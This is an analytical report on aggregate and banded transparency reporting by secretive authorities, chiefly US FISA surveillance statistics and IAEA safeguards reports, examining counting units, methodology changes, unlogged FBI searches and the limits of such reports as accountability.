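# Aggregate and Banded Transparency Reports by Secretive Authorities

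## Secret programmes and the four kinds of public report they produce

In an aggregate report, an authority publishes totals or summary findings about secret cases without describing any single case. In the United States, intelligence agencies publish yearly statistics on their surveillance, and companies that must hand over customers' data publish figures on the demands they receive. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, publishes a yearly finding on whether states have kept their nuclear material in peaceful use.

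These reports exist because an agency that names the people whose telephones it taps makes the taps useless, but if it publishes nothing, citizens can't tell whether it taps a hundred telephones or a hundred thousand. They also have to take its word that it keeps to the law. The intelligence committee of the US House of Representatives faced this problem in the 1980s, when its legal duty to report on foreign intelligence surveillance was about to expire. In the House of Representatives' *Implementation of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*, the committee promised to keep issuing an unclassified yearly report because of "the secrecy which must envelop" such surveillance. It reported 549 applications to the court and 549 orders for 1983, but "for security reasons" it could not discuss the categories of surveillance with any specificity. It noted only that surveillance of foreign powers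 and their non-American agents had increased significantly, with a smaller rise for Americans.

### Surveillance orders and gag orders

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) governs surveillance that the US government conducts to gather foreign intelligence rather than evidence of ordinary crime. The Act created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, or FISA Court, whose eleven members are federal district judges designated by the Chief Justice. In the standard procedure, the government applies for an order against a particular target. A judge must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one, and that the target uses, or is about to use, the line, account or premises to be monitored. Only the government appears before the judge, and the resulting orders are classified, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA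 Section 702's Repeal* (2026). If the government intends to use the material in a criminal case, it must give notice, so the target may learn of the surveillance. The government gave such notice in six proceedings in 2025, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies.

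Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, does not require a separate order for each target. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write a certification that sets out how the agencies will choose targets, handle Americans' information and may search what they collect. The FISA Court reviews the certification and can approve it for up to a year. Within those limits, the agencies select foreigners abroad and direct communications companies to help. They can also collect messages that Americans send to these foreigners, and Congress has argued for years over whether officials should need a warrant to search for those Americans' messages.

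Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection continues because the law keeps existing authorisations in force until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service. The court reportedly gave its last yearly approval in March, and Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, puts the end date at 17 March 2027. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that, as of 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to restore the section through the annual defence bill.

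A national security letter (NSL) is a written demand, usually from the FBI, for customer records held by telephone and internet companies, banks or credit agencies. It involves no judge at the outset. Five statutes provide for such letters, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2015 legal survey, *National Security Letters in Foreign Intelligence Investigations*. The letter usually comes with a nondisclosure order, often called a gag order, which legally bars the recipient from revealing the demand. FISA orders for business records have carried the same duty. Their recipients could tell a lawyer, the people they needed in order to comply, and anyone else the FBI allowed, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Uniting and Strengthening America by Fulfilling Rights* (2015).

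The early gag on NSLs was even harsher. In *Doe v. Ashcroft*, a federal court objected that it applied "in every case, to every person, in perpetuity", and found that it violated the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. Congress responded in 2006 by creating a procedure for court review and explicitly allowing recipients to consult a lawyer, and it revised the review procedure in 2015. The gag still puts a company in an awkward position, since its customers may want to know whether the government has asked about them, and only the company and the government know.

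### What nuclear inspectors verify, and for whom

The IAEA keeps a different kind of secret. States sign safeguards agreements with the agency, which carries out inspections to verify that they use nuclear material and technology only for peaceful purposes. Inspectors compare the uranium and plutonium at a plant with the operator's records, take samples, and leave seals and cameras to show whether anyone has moved material between visits. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

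A government that gives up nuclear weapons wants to know that its neighbours have done the same, but it cannot send its own engineers into their fuel plants. It relies on the agency's inspectors, who report through the Director General to the Board of Governors, a body of member states. A state that opens a plant to inspectors also shows them commercial and security secrets, and it would hesitate to do so if the findings were published immediately. Olli Heinonen, a former head of the agency's safeguards department, accepted this limit in a 2017 paper for the think tank FDD. He wrote that the agency must protect confidential safeguards information while giving enough transparency for the international community to track how the agency meets its obligations.

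The IAEA therefore gives its Board the Safeguards Implementation Report, a restricted document with details of inspection performance, and gives the public a shorter Safeguards Statement. The National Security Archive's *International Atomic Energy Agency Lacks Transparency, Observers and Researchers Say* records that the agency's Secretariat proposed to open most Board documents after two years but made an exception for the Safeguards Implementation Report.

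### A count, a band, a silence and a verdict

Out of these arrangements come four forms of public report. They differ in who speaks and in how much the reader gets.

An exact count is a figure that an authority publishes about its own activity. "Exact" means only that the figure is a single number instead of a range. The main example is ODNI's yearly report, which gives 349,823 foreign targets under Section 702 for 2025. ODNI labels this figure an estimate, and it sometimes revises old figures after an audit or a legal review. It defines its terms at length but often withholds the reason for a change because, it explains, many of the causes are sensitive. Readers may therefore never learn why the number of targets rose by a fifth in 2025.

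A band is a fixed range, such as 0–999, that stands in for the exact number. In the American system, a company that receives secret demands publishes the band its total falls into, so readers learn only an upper and a lower limit. A firm that received no demands and a firm that received nine hundred can both report 0–999. A small provider's customers therefore can't tell from the band whether the first demand has arrived, which is what they would most like to know.

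A warrant canary is a company's regularly repeated statement that it has received no secret order. When an order arrives, the company withdraws the statement or lets it lapse. Suppose an email provider posts such a notice every quarter and in October posts nothing. Its customers may infer that an order came between July and October. They get at most one bit of information, and it is unreliable, since the notice could also be missing because of a new lawyer or a forgetful employee.

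In a summary verdict, an inspectorate gives the reader its conclusion about another party without the evidence. The IAEA calls its verdicts safeguards conclusions. *IAEA Safeguards Implementation Report (SIR) Covering 1977*, a declassified memorandum by two US Nuclear Regulatory Commission officials (Smith and Shea, 1978), records an early set. The agency had concluded that none of the 40 states with safeguards in full operation had diverted nuclear material. For 34 of them, it considered its checks adequate to confirm the quantities present; for the other six, it relied at least partly on qualitative judgement. An inspectorate can also report that it was unable to reach a conclusion. The summary of the IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020) says that the agency could not draw its strongest finding again for one state, the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material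 there remained in peaceful activities. The summary gives neither the state's name nor the reason.

The publishers keep secrets for different parties and have different interests in what they report. ODNI keeps the government's own secrets and decides, within the law, how much to release, so its figures are a self-report. The company keeps a secret the government has imposed on it, and it may have a commercial reason to show customers that it receives few demands. The IAEA keeps the secrets of the states it inspects. It has no obvious stake in clearing a particular state, but its report also reflects on the quality of its own inspections, so in that respect it is judging itself.

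### Transparency, accountability and assurance

Officials tend to present these publications as a form of accountability. ODNI writes that its report "enhances the IC's [intelligence community's] accountability to the public". Whether that is right depends on what accountability means, and the word is loose enough to cover almost any form of good government. Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht, proposed a stricter definition in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

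Transparency requires only that information be released, which is much less than accountability requires. Bovens regards open government as an important precondition of accountability but not sufficient for it, because information can be published without any particular forum scrutinising it. ODNI's report meets part of his test, because the law obliges the office to publish and the report contains explanations. But a citizen who reads that the number of targets rose by 58,000 cannot summon an official to say who they were.

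Other bodies can go further, mostly in private. The FISA Court requires the government to report every compliance incident it identifies, and the court can narrow or end the government's authority to collect. Congressional committees hold classified hearings, and Congress can let a power lapse, as it did in June 2026. The statistics may have had little to do with that lapse, since Sledge traces the collapse in Democratic support to the President's choice of a temporary head for ODNI.

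There is a case for a less strict definition of accountability. Scholars disagree over whether accountability requires possible sanctions, and Bovens, who thinks it does, accepts informal ones such as bad publicity. He also counts journalists among the possible forums. On that reading, a surprising figure in a public report can start a process of accountability if a reporter or senator takes it up. This seems the fairest description of what government counts can do. They provide material to people who can ask questions, but how far those questions get depends on powers that the report does not supply. Company figures are further from accountability, because a company that publishes a band is giving information about the government's conduct, and the government itself has not explained anything.

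To give an assurance, a trusted body examines what the public may not see and vouches for the result, much as an auditor signs a company's accounts. Readers do not need the data, but they do need grounds to trust the body and some idea of what it checked. Smith and Shea had the main part of the restricted report for 1977, but they still could not judge whether the IAEA's verification had been adequate, because the agency gave no criteria for adequacy and did not explain the phrase "confirmed to the satisfaction of the Secretariat". To accept such an assurance, readers have to trust the inspectors' standard as well as their honesty.

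### How the reports began

The American counts began with FISA, which required the Attorney General to send a report every April to Congress and the administrative office of the federal courts. The U.S. Code's *Report to Administrative Office of the United States Court and to Congress* (2000) preserves this duty. The first report, a letter from Attorney General Benjamin Civiletti, was four sentences long. It listed 199 applications and 207 orders for 1979, with no application refused and no order modified. It does not explain why the court issued more orders than the government had applied for. The following year's figures, from the Office of the Attorney General (1981), show a smaller excess, with 319 applications and 322 orders.

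The IAEA's series began at almost the same time, with a first safeguards implementation report that covered 1976 and appeared in 1977. The agency disguised the states in these early reports, but Smith and Shea note that by 1978 American officials had worked out which countries belonged to which group, though not which of them had the serious problems. This is an example of disclosure risk, the chance that a published total will reveal a fact about a single protected case. Smith and Shea also found the main part of the second report "less specific and forthcoming" than that of the first, and warned that if this continued, the whole report would be of only limited use.

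For three decades the public figures on FISA remained sparse. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, released classified documents on the programmes of the National Security Agency. They included a FISA Court order of April 2013 that compelled the telephone company Verizon to hand over records of all calls on its systems, every day for three months. A tally of orders counts that demand as one order, even though it covered every call. The House Judiciary Committee later recounted that the records included the numbers on each call, its time and its length.

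ODNI published its first statistical report a year later, in June 2014. The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 then banned the bulk collection of such records, made part of the government's reporting a legal duty, and let companies disclose the extent of the demands they had received. Congress added further reporting duties in 2017 and 2024. The thirteenth ODNI report came out in April 2026, while Congress was debating whether to renew Section 702. After more than a decade of these reports, supporters and critics still could not agree on what the figures showed, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit — and can't explain* (2026).

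## What one unit in a US surveillance statistic stands for

Part of this disagreement is about reporting units, meaning what each statistic counts as one. ODNI's report for 2025 uses seven main units: the order, the target, the query term, the query, the unique identifier, the national security letter and the request for information. Few of the figures count people. One unit may stand for a search that an analyst ran in a few seconds, or for a court order that brought in tens of thousands of telephone numbers. ODNI gives a counting rule for each unit, often with a worked example, so a patient reader can find out what a figure measures.

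In the rules, a selector is a telephone number, email address or similar identifier from which an agency collects communications. A U.S. person is a citizen, a lawful permanent resident, a company incorporated in the United States, or an association with many American members. A query is a search of material the government already holds.

| Unit | What adds one to the count | 2025 figure |
|---|---|---|
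| Order that requires probable cause | A ruling that grants or denies an application, or renews an order | 278 |
| Target of such orders | A person, group or foreign power, however many orders name it | 606 |
| Section 702 order | A ruling on one or more certifications | 3 |
| Section 702 target | The user of one selector, or of several that the agencies have linked | 349,823 |
| U.S. person query term (NSA, CIA, National Counterterrorism Center) | A distinct search term, however often analysts use it | 7,724 |
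| U.S. person query of metadata (NSA) | Every search | 8,328 |
| U.S. person query (FBI) | A distinct search term, however often agents use it | 7,413 |
| Unique identifier (business records) | A telephone number or email address of a target or a contact | 268,369 |
| National security letter | A letter | 8,865 |
| Request for information | Each item that a letter asks about, such as one email address | 29,203 |

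### Orders and their reach

ODNI counts an order when the FISA Court grants or denies an application. Renewing an order adds one to the total, but amending it to add a newly discovered account does not. An order to watch an American abroad under Section 704 of FISA lasts at most 90 days, so watching one such person for a full year takes four or five orders. A single order can also cover four people. At least one of the 278 orders in 2025 was a denial. In January the court denied an FBI application to use a classified technique because the FBI had not shown probable cause for each line or place it wanted to monitor.

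The number of Section 702 orders is almost unrelated to the amount of surveillance. The court issued three in 2025. One approved the yearly renewal of three certifications, on terrorism, weapons proliferation and foreign governments. Another refused a new certification on drug trafficking, and the last approved it after the government amended it. In 2021 the court issued no Section 702 orders, because it extended its review of the new certifications and left the 2020 order in force. The agencies still had 232,432 targets that year, according to ODNI's report for 2022.

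Business records show the sharpest contrast between the number of orders and the amount of data they collect. FISA allows the government to seek an order compelling a company to hand over records, and Congress widened this power in 2001 through Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act. In 2013, a single order under Section 215 required Verizon to hand over records of every call. The wider power now applies only to older investigations and offences. Applications under it must now name a specific selection term, such as a person, an account or an address, to narrow what the company hands over, but the amount of data one order yields still varies enormously.

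| Year | Business-records orders | Targets | Unique identifiers | Identifiers per order (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6 | 6 | 5,421 | 900 |
| 2024 | 8 | 5 | 63,260 | 7,900 |
| 2025 | 3 | 3 | 268,369 | 89,500 |

In 2025 the government obtained four times as many telephone numbers and email addresses under this power as in 2024, although it went to court less often. A reader who looked only at the number of orders would conclude that it had used the power much less.

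ODNI explains the identifier count with an imaginary John Doe, who has email accounts with three providers. The court approves an application for his records, and each provider returns ten addresses that were in contact with him. If none of the thirty overlap, ODNI reports one order, one target and 33 identifiers, which are Doe's three addresses plus the thirty returned. ODNI does not separate targets' identifiers from contacts' in its real figures, but there were only three targets in 2025, so nearly all of that year's 268,369 identifiers almost certainly belonged to contacts. The total is also not a count of people, because one person may have several addresses and ODNI leaves out any telephone number that appears on a paper receipt or in a shop's surveillance video.

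In its yearly letter to Congress, the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) reports that two of the three applications in 2025 used a selection term that did not specifically identify an individual, an account or a personal device. The law also allows other terms, such as an address. Broader terms might explain why so few orders produced so many identifiers, but neither the Department nor ODNI makes that connection.

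The same is true, on a smaller scale, of pen registers, which record the numbers a telephone dials or receives but not the conversation. ODNI reports one order and one target for each of 2024 and 2025, but the number of identifiers collected fell by about a third, from 30,301 to 19,484. There are no figures after 2018 for call detail records, which the NSA once obtained under a separate power. The NSA suspended that collection in 2019 and deleted what it had gathered, and the power expired in March 2020.

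### Why 349,823 targets are not 349,823 people

ODNI defines a target as a person, a group, an organisation or a foreign power that uses a selector. For Section 702, it counts each selector as a separate target unless the agencies have information that links several selectors to one user. A courier in Dubai who uses two telephones and an email account would count as three targets until an analyst connected them, and as one target afterwards, although the agencies would collect the same messages. An organisation with forty members can also count as one target.

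Unlinked selectors push the total above the number of people under surveillance and groups push it below, so the figure is neither a maximum nor a minimum. ODNI defends its treatment of selectors by saying that it reduces the risk of understating how many persons the agencies target, and for a public report overstating is the better error. However, the total can change even when the surveillance has not. It falls if analysts get better at matching accounts to their owners and rises if foreigners spread their conversations over more apps.

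The agencies added 57,999 targets in 2025, against about 23,200 in 2024 and 22,500 in 2023. ODNI describes the 2025 increase as "in line with" those of earlier years, which is true of its direction but not its size. The new certification on drug trafficking may account for some of the difference, since the court approved it in April 2025. It probably doesn't account for all of it, because the agencies had only recently begun to use that authority, according to the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) by the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog.

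The 606 targets of probable-cause orders are easier to interpret, because the government must make a case to a judge about each one. ODNI counts a target once even if four applications name it. It also gives a separate count of U.S. persons, who made up 49 of the 606. The U.S. Department of Justice reports on much of the same surveillance, but it says only that electronic surveillance orders targeted between 500 and 999 persons, of whom between zero and 499 were U.S. persons.

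### Letters, requests and the people behind them

When the FBI sends one provider a national security letter about three email addresses, ODNI counts one letter and three requests for information. The two counts can move in opposite directions. From 2023 to 2024, letters fell from 11,158 to 10,854 while requests rose from 32,946 to 37,267, and in 2025 both fell.

ODNI warns that the number of requests is much larger than the number of people concerned, because the FBI often sends several letters about one person, under different statutes or for different accounts. ODNI doesn't give the number of people, but the Justice Department does in its letter. It lists 7,519 requests about 1,962 U.S. persons, 14,004 requests about 3,819 other persons, and 7,680 requests for only the subscriber details of 1,690 persons, whom the law does not require it to sort by nationality. The requests add up to ODNI's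 29,203 and the persons to 7,471, which is about four requests per person. Even 7,471 may be too high, because the Department says it counts someone twice if two letters spell the name differently or rest on different legal powers.

The same activity can therefore be counted as 8,865 letters, 29,203 requests or roughly 7,500 persons. Most of ODNI's other figures have no such companion number, so the reader has to guess at the ratio between units.

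### Search terms and searches

The agencies count their searches for Americans' communications in two ways. When analysts search the contents of messages, the agencies count each search term once, however often it is used. When analysts search only metadata, meaning details such as who called whom and when, the agencies count every search. If NSA analysts used one American's telephone number in fifteen searches of each kind, they would add one to the contents figure and fifteen to the metadata figure. Adding the 7,724 terms to the 8,328 metadata searches would therefore give neither the total number of terms nor the total number of searches.

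The figure of 7,724 combines two kinds of count. The NSA counts terms its lawyers have approved, whether or not anyone uses them, while the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center count terms their staff have used. ODNI concludes that the total is probably slightly too high. One person can also account for several terms. In ODNI's example, a single American accounts for ten, including a name, a passport number and several email addresses.

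Old totals in this series can change too. In 2022 the NSA discovered errors in its figures for the previous five years, partly because of gaps in the training of new staff. It had missed 4,185 approved terms for 2018, and adding them raised that year's total from 9,707 to 13,892, according to ODNI's report for 2022. The corrections did not reverse any year's rise or fall, but they changed the sizes a great deal. The increase between 2017 and 2018 went from 29 per cent to 108 per cent. In the same year the CIA began to search contents and metadata together after a change to its systems, so its metadata searches moved from one series to the other.

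### The FBI's fall from 3.4 million to 7,413

The number of FBI searches has mattered more to the argument over warrants than any other figure in these reports. The FBI counts these searches yearly from December through November because the FISA Court set that calendar.

| Twelve months to November | Every search counted | Distinct terms only |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,324,057 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 3,394,053 | 2,964,643 |
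| 2022 | 204,090 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | – | 57,094 |
| 2024 | – | 5,518 |
| 2025 | – | 7,413 |

When ODNI first published an FBI figure, for 2021, the FBI's systems could count only total searches, including repeats. For the next report, the FBI listed the U.S. person queries in each database, deleted repeated terms, merged the lists and deleted repeats again. It also recalculated the figures for the two earlier years. The privacy group EPIC pointed out in *New ODNI National Security Transparency Report* that the new figure does not count repeat searches for the same American.

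The figures of 3.4 million for 2021 and 119,383 for 2022 are in different units. The apparent fall between them is 3.27 million, but the fall is 3.19 million if both years follow the old counting rule and 2.85 million if both follow the new one. The change in counting therefore accounts for between 3 and 13 per cent of the apparent fall, depending on which rule is used for both years, and the rest is a fall in recorded searches. Old figures can't be converted into new ones at a fixed rate, because repeats made up 13 per cent of all searches in 2021 and 42 per cent in 2022.

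The choice of rule matters more for the following year. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, an article by critics of the searches, gives around 200,000 for 2022 and 57,094 for 2023, and notes that the FBI changed its method in between. Those numbers imply that searches fell by 72 per cent, but the fall is 52 per cent under the distinct-term rule, for which ODNI gives figures in both years. The article also treats the 2023 figure as an approximate number of U.S. persons. It can't be that, because one person can account for several terms, as in ODNI's example of one American with ten.

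Several real changes explain the rest of the fall. In the first half of 2021 the FBI ran about 1.9 million queries, all in one investigation, on possible victims of foreign hackers who were trying to break into American infrastructure. Without them the 2021 total would have been between 1.1 and 1.5 million, so comparisons with 2021 make later years look better. ODNI also compares 2022 with 2020, which avoids this problem, and still finds a fall of about 85 per cent.

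In the summer of 2021 the FBI changed its software as well. Until then, an agent who searched several databases at once searched the Section 702 material by default, possibly without realising it. Agents now have to opt in. This reduced the actual number of searches of this material for Americans, not just the reported count. But the drop is weak evidence that agents had become less interested in Americans. An agent who typed the same name in 2020 and 2022 might have searched Section 702 data only the first time.

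The next large drop, of 90 per cent, came in 2024. That April, Congress passed the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, which requires FBI staff to write a justification and get approval before each U.S. person query, and bans most searches that look only for evidence of a crime. The staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board think the rules are deterring unnecessary searches, but they also report that the government cited paperwork, "audit fatigue" and fear of punishment for a mistake. The total doesn't show how much of the drop came from avoiding needless searches and how much from staff being afraid to run useful ones. It also leaves out some searches that the FBI never logged, as Just Security emphasises.

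One known overcount remains after all these changes. The FBI can run many searches together as a "batch job" if they share a justification. If one term in a batch of 50 relates to an American and the other 49 to foreigners, the FBI's system labels all 50 as U.S. person queries. This ensures that the rules protecting Americans apply to every term that might need them, but it inflates the count, and removing duplicates does not correct it. In 2025 the FBI ran 3,486 approved queries with the batch tool. If they all fall within the 7,413, this error could affect almost half of the total. Agents may also be using the tool less than before, since FBI lawyers must now approve batches of any size. Part of the fall since 2021 could therefore come from the system mislabeling fewer queries about foreigners, but ODNI gives no batch figures for earlier years to confirm this.

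Small differences in wording also make the 2025 figures easy to misread. ODNI describes the increase from 5,518 to 7,413, which is 34 per cent, as slight. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans' data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026) gives the increase more prominence, but it says that searches rose from 5,518 "in December 2024" to 7,413 "in November 2025", as if these were monthly totals, when each covers a year. The FBI also ran 1,081 searches solely for evidence of a crime, all of them to meet disclosure duties in litigation. This figure cannot be meaningfully expressed as a percentage of the 7,413, because ODNI includes repeats only in the 1,081.

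In the executive summary of its 2025 report, ODNI writes that "the methodology for counting does not change", but some twenty pages later it records that the FBI changed its method for the 2022 figures. When ODNI released those figures, it drew attention to "a new methodology" and explained that the aim was to bring the FBI closer to the other agencies. The summary's claim may be fair for 2023 to 2025, the years that the report prints side by side, but it is wrong for the series as a whole, and a reader who trusted it would have no reason to look for the break. ODNI handled the change itself well. It published three years of figures under both rules, so outsiders can separate the effect of the new rule from the fall in searches.

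### A single report that nearly doubled a total

Even when the counting rule stays the same, one event can dominate a year's total. When the NSA mentions an American in an intelligence report based on Section 702 material, it usually hides the person's identity behind a phrase such as "a named U.S. person". Officials elsewhere can ask for the name, and the NSA counts each identity it reveals ("unmasks") in response. It unmasked 31,330 identities in 2023, 12,873 in 2024 and 24,487 in 2025.

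Those three numbers are weak evidence of political appetite for Americans' names. ODNI attributes the high totals in both 2023 and 2025 to a single report about attempts by foreign hackers to compromise critical infrastructure. Many of the identities may not have been individuals, since companies are U.S. persons and the NSA also masks email addresses. Other measures moved quite differently in 2025. The number of NSA reports with masked identities fell from 2,807 to 2,423. Requests for unmasking, which ODNI counts across all the intelligence agencies and all their sources, rose by 12 per cent, even with one agency's figures missing.

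ODNI's explanation is useful, but it omits the number of identities that came from the hacking report, so outsiders cannot subtract them to see the underlying trend.

### Two official counts of the same court's work

The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts separately reports on the FISA Court's rulings each year. Its *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* gives the number of applications the court received and what it did with them. For 2024, ODNI reports two Section 702 orders, while the Administrative Office lists no Section 702 orders granted and three modified.

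ODNI and the Administrative Office are both correct, but they count different units. ODNI counts each court order once, even if it approves several certifications, while the Administrative Office counts each certification. The March 2025 order, which renewed three certifications, is one order for ODNI and three under the Administrative Office's rule. "Granted" covers only orders that the court approved without a substantive change, and "modified" covers those it approved with one, such as a shorter duration or an extra reporting duty. A reader who saw a zero under "granted" might therefore think that the court had blocked Section 702 for the year, even if it had approved orders with changes.

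The gap is wider for ordinary surveillance applications. The government must show the court a draft at least seven days before it wants a ruling, and it may revise or withdraw the draft after learning of the judge's objections. The U.S. Department of Justice counts only final applications. It filed 254 in 2025, of which 250 asked for electronic surveillance. The court approved collection in all 250 and modified eight of the proposed orders. The Administrative Office counts from the drafts. It reported that the government submitted 257 proposed applications, and that the court modified 82 of the orders, refused 15 in part and refused three applications outright. By this count the court altered or refused 39 per cent of what the government first asked for, whereas by the Department's count it seems to approve almost everything unchanged.

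The Administrative Office's count is the better guide to how much the judges challenge the government, but it misses some of their influence. The office does not record a modification when the court's questions lead the government to add facts to an application but the proposed order stays the same.

Counts can also differ because ODNI assigns an application to the year of the ruling and the Department to the year of filing. The Department reports 250 approvals out of 250, while ODNI reports a refusal in January 2025. The government probably filed the refused application in 2024, because the Administrative Office lists one electronic surveillance application as still pending at the end of that year, and the Department notes that the court ruled on it in 2025.

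### Comparisons that hold under a constant rule

The figures are most reliable for following one row over time, provided its counting rule hasn't changed. ODNI reported 1,437 probable-cause orders and 129,080 Section 702 targets for 2017, according to HSToday's *ODNI Releases Annual Transparency Report on Use of National Security Authorities*. By 2025 the orders had fallen by four fifths, and the targets had nearly tripled. Neither figure is a number of people, and the comparison doesn't prove that one kind of surveillance replaced the other. But uncertainty about how many selectors belong to each foreigner is very unlikely to explain such large changes in opposite directions.

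Readers can also combine related figures that share a definition. The FBI received material on 3.67 per cent of Section 702 targets in 2024 and 3.02 per cent in 2025. Multiplying these percentages by the total number of targets gives about 10,700 targets in 2024 and 10,600 in 2025. So the pool that FBI agents can search hardly changed in size despite the large increase in targets in 2025, which readers couldn't tell from the percentages or the totals alone.

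The NSA's figure includes terms that it approved but never used, and the FBI's includes foreigners from mixed batches, so both are more likely to overstate the recorded searches than to understate them. A zero avoids most of the difficulties with units, because readers don't need to know whether it refers to cases, suspects or search terms. For example, ODNI reports that from 2023 to 2025 the FBI opened no ordinary criminal investigation of a U.S. person on the basis of Section 702 material. What counts as "ordinary" is still open to question, since the figure leaves out anyone the FBI considers a threat to national security.

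The lapse of Section 702 could soon complicate these comparisons. If Congress does not restore it, the government will generally need an individual court order for each target once the present authorisations expire, according to the Congressional Research Service. The number of probable-cause orders would then probably rise, perhaps steeply, even if the agencies were watching far fewer foreigners.

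## What the US surveillance statistics leave out

Even when a counting rule stays the same, a comparison between two years can mislead if the agency failed to record some of the events the rule covers. Completeness is the share of these events that a count includes. Readers can't judge it from the published number, because a total that omits ten thousand searches looks as exact as one that omits none.

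The American figures have gaps for three reasons. Agencies sometimes fail to count events the law requires them to count, as when an agent searches for an American's messages and the software keeps no record. Some activity falls outside every reporting duty, including most of the surveillance the agencies conduct abroad without using FISA. And for some questions, such as how many Americans' messages end up in the Section 702 collection, the government says it cannot produce a number. Better record-keeping would fix only the failures to count. Extending the reporting duties would take a new law, and there is a dispute over whether a useful estimate of the Section 702 number is feasible.

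### An FBI filter that searched without a log

The best-documented failure to count involves a feature of the FBI's main database for Section 702 material. *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (DOJ Office of the Inspector General, 2025) describes how an agent who had run a search could open an "advanced filter function" and see a list of "participants", the people who had been in contact with a foreign target. Choosing a participant brought up that person's communications. For example, an agent who looked up a suspected arms dealer in Istanbul might notice an Ohio exporter of machine parts on the list and click once to see the exporter's messages to the dealer. The FBI regarded that click as sorting through results it already had, so it did not count the click as a new search.

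Each click on the filter in fact ran a new search of the raw data, with the participant's account as the search term, as the FISA Court explained in a March 2025 opinion that the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board quote. Most of the legal safeguards apply only if a search counts as a "query". When FBI staff run a query about an American, they must record the term, write down a reason and get approval beforehand, and the Justice Department must audit the query afterwards. The FBI had built none of this into the filter, and the database did not log the clicks.

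Lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division (NSD), which supervises the FBI's searches, found the problem largely by watching agents use the database. They have no access to it themselves, but they sometimes observe agents using it during office reviews and training. They became aware of the filter in or around August 2024 and told the court. NSD sent the court an update in December and concluded in February 2025 that using the filter counted as a query. The FBI switched the filter off later that month, rebuilt it so that each use creates a record and prompts the agent for the usual justification, and turned it back on later in 2025.

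According to the Board's staff, the filter had been in use since 2014. The yearly FBI totals that ODNI published for 2020 to 2024 are therefore all incomplete, as are the first months of the 2025 figure. The FBI now counts each use of the filter, so some of the reported increase in 2025 may be searches that agents were already making but that went uncounted.

ODNI published the 2024 figure in April 2025, about two months after NSD had reached its conclusion. Just Security points out that ODNI's report did not mention the untracked searches. The court's opinion described the filter, but ODNI (2025) did not release the opinion until 12 September. For five months, the public had an official figure that the government knew was incomplete, with no warning that it was.

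Officials and critics disagree about how much harm the filter did. The Board's staff consider the privacy risk "likely to have been minimal", because the filter almost always returned messages that the original search had already found. NSD similarly reasoned that if the first search was lawful, most of the filter searches that followed would probably have met the legal standard too, though not necessarily all.

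This is a good argument about access, since the agent could have scrolled down to the same messages, but it is weaker about the purpose of the search. In the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025), the judge explains that the rules for searches about Americans are especially important because such a search usually reflects an interest in a particular American, who was never a target, and intrudes further on that person's privacy. An agent who picks the Ohio exporter out of forty contacts is showing that kind of interest.

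The staff report also softens the Justice Department's findings. According to the Inspector General, NSD assessed that the filter "likely generated U.S. person queries", which likely broke the rules on approval, justification and records. The staff report describes a "possibility" that the filter generated noncompliant queries. It adds that NSD found nothing affirmatively indicating "such queries", but in the Inspector General's text "such queries" refers only to searches on sensitive subjects, such as politicians, and searches solely for evidence of a crime. A lack of evidence would mean little anyway, because there was no log to examine.

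### The 2026 opinion that remains secret

The problem may extend beyond the FBI. On 17 March 2026 the FISA Court approved the Section 702 programme for another year in an opinion that is still classified. The New York Times obtained unclassified talking points the administration had sent to members of Congress, and reported on 9 April that the judge had objected to tools for processing messages at agencies with access to the raw data. The American Prospect (2026) reported that the court ordered the agencies to "re-engineer the filter tools" to comply with the rules on searches about Americans.

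The four agencies that receive raw Section 702 material are the FBI, the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center. If the three besides the FBI also had tools that ran unrecorded searches, their combined figure of 7,724 search terms for 2025 is too low as well. The press reports do not establish how many agencies the judge criticised or whether their tools worked like the FBI's. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute that campaigns for a warrant requirement, told The American Prospect that it was unclear how analysts picked out Americans from the lists.

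FISA Court opinions with significant legal interpretations must undergo a declassification review and become public within 180 days. ODNI met that deadline with two days to spare in 2025. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reports that ODNI missed the deadline for an opinion due by 13 September 2026. In a letter that Senator Ron Wyden secured on 30 April, the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee had written that they expected the opinion's release within 15 days, so that it could inform the debate on renewing Section 702.

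Congress never had that debate with the opinion public, and Section 702 lapsed on Friday 12 June. Mike Masnick (2026), who writes for the technology site Techdirt, blames President Trump's attempt to tie renewal to a voting bill, while Sledge emphasises Trump's choice of a temporary head for ODNI. The court's approval still allows collection until March 2027, although it does not extend the law itself, as Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) noted before the lapse. The programme now depends on a ruling that the public cannot read and that reportedly faults the agencies' searches.

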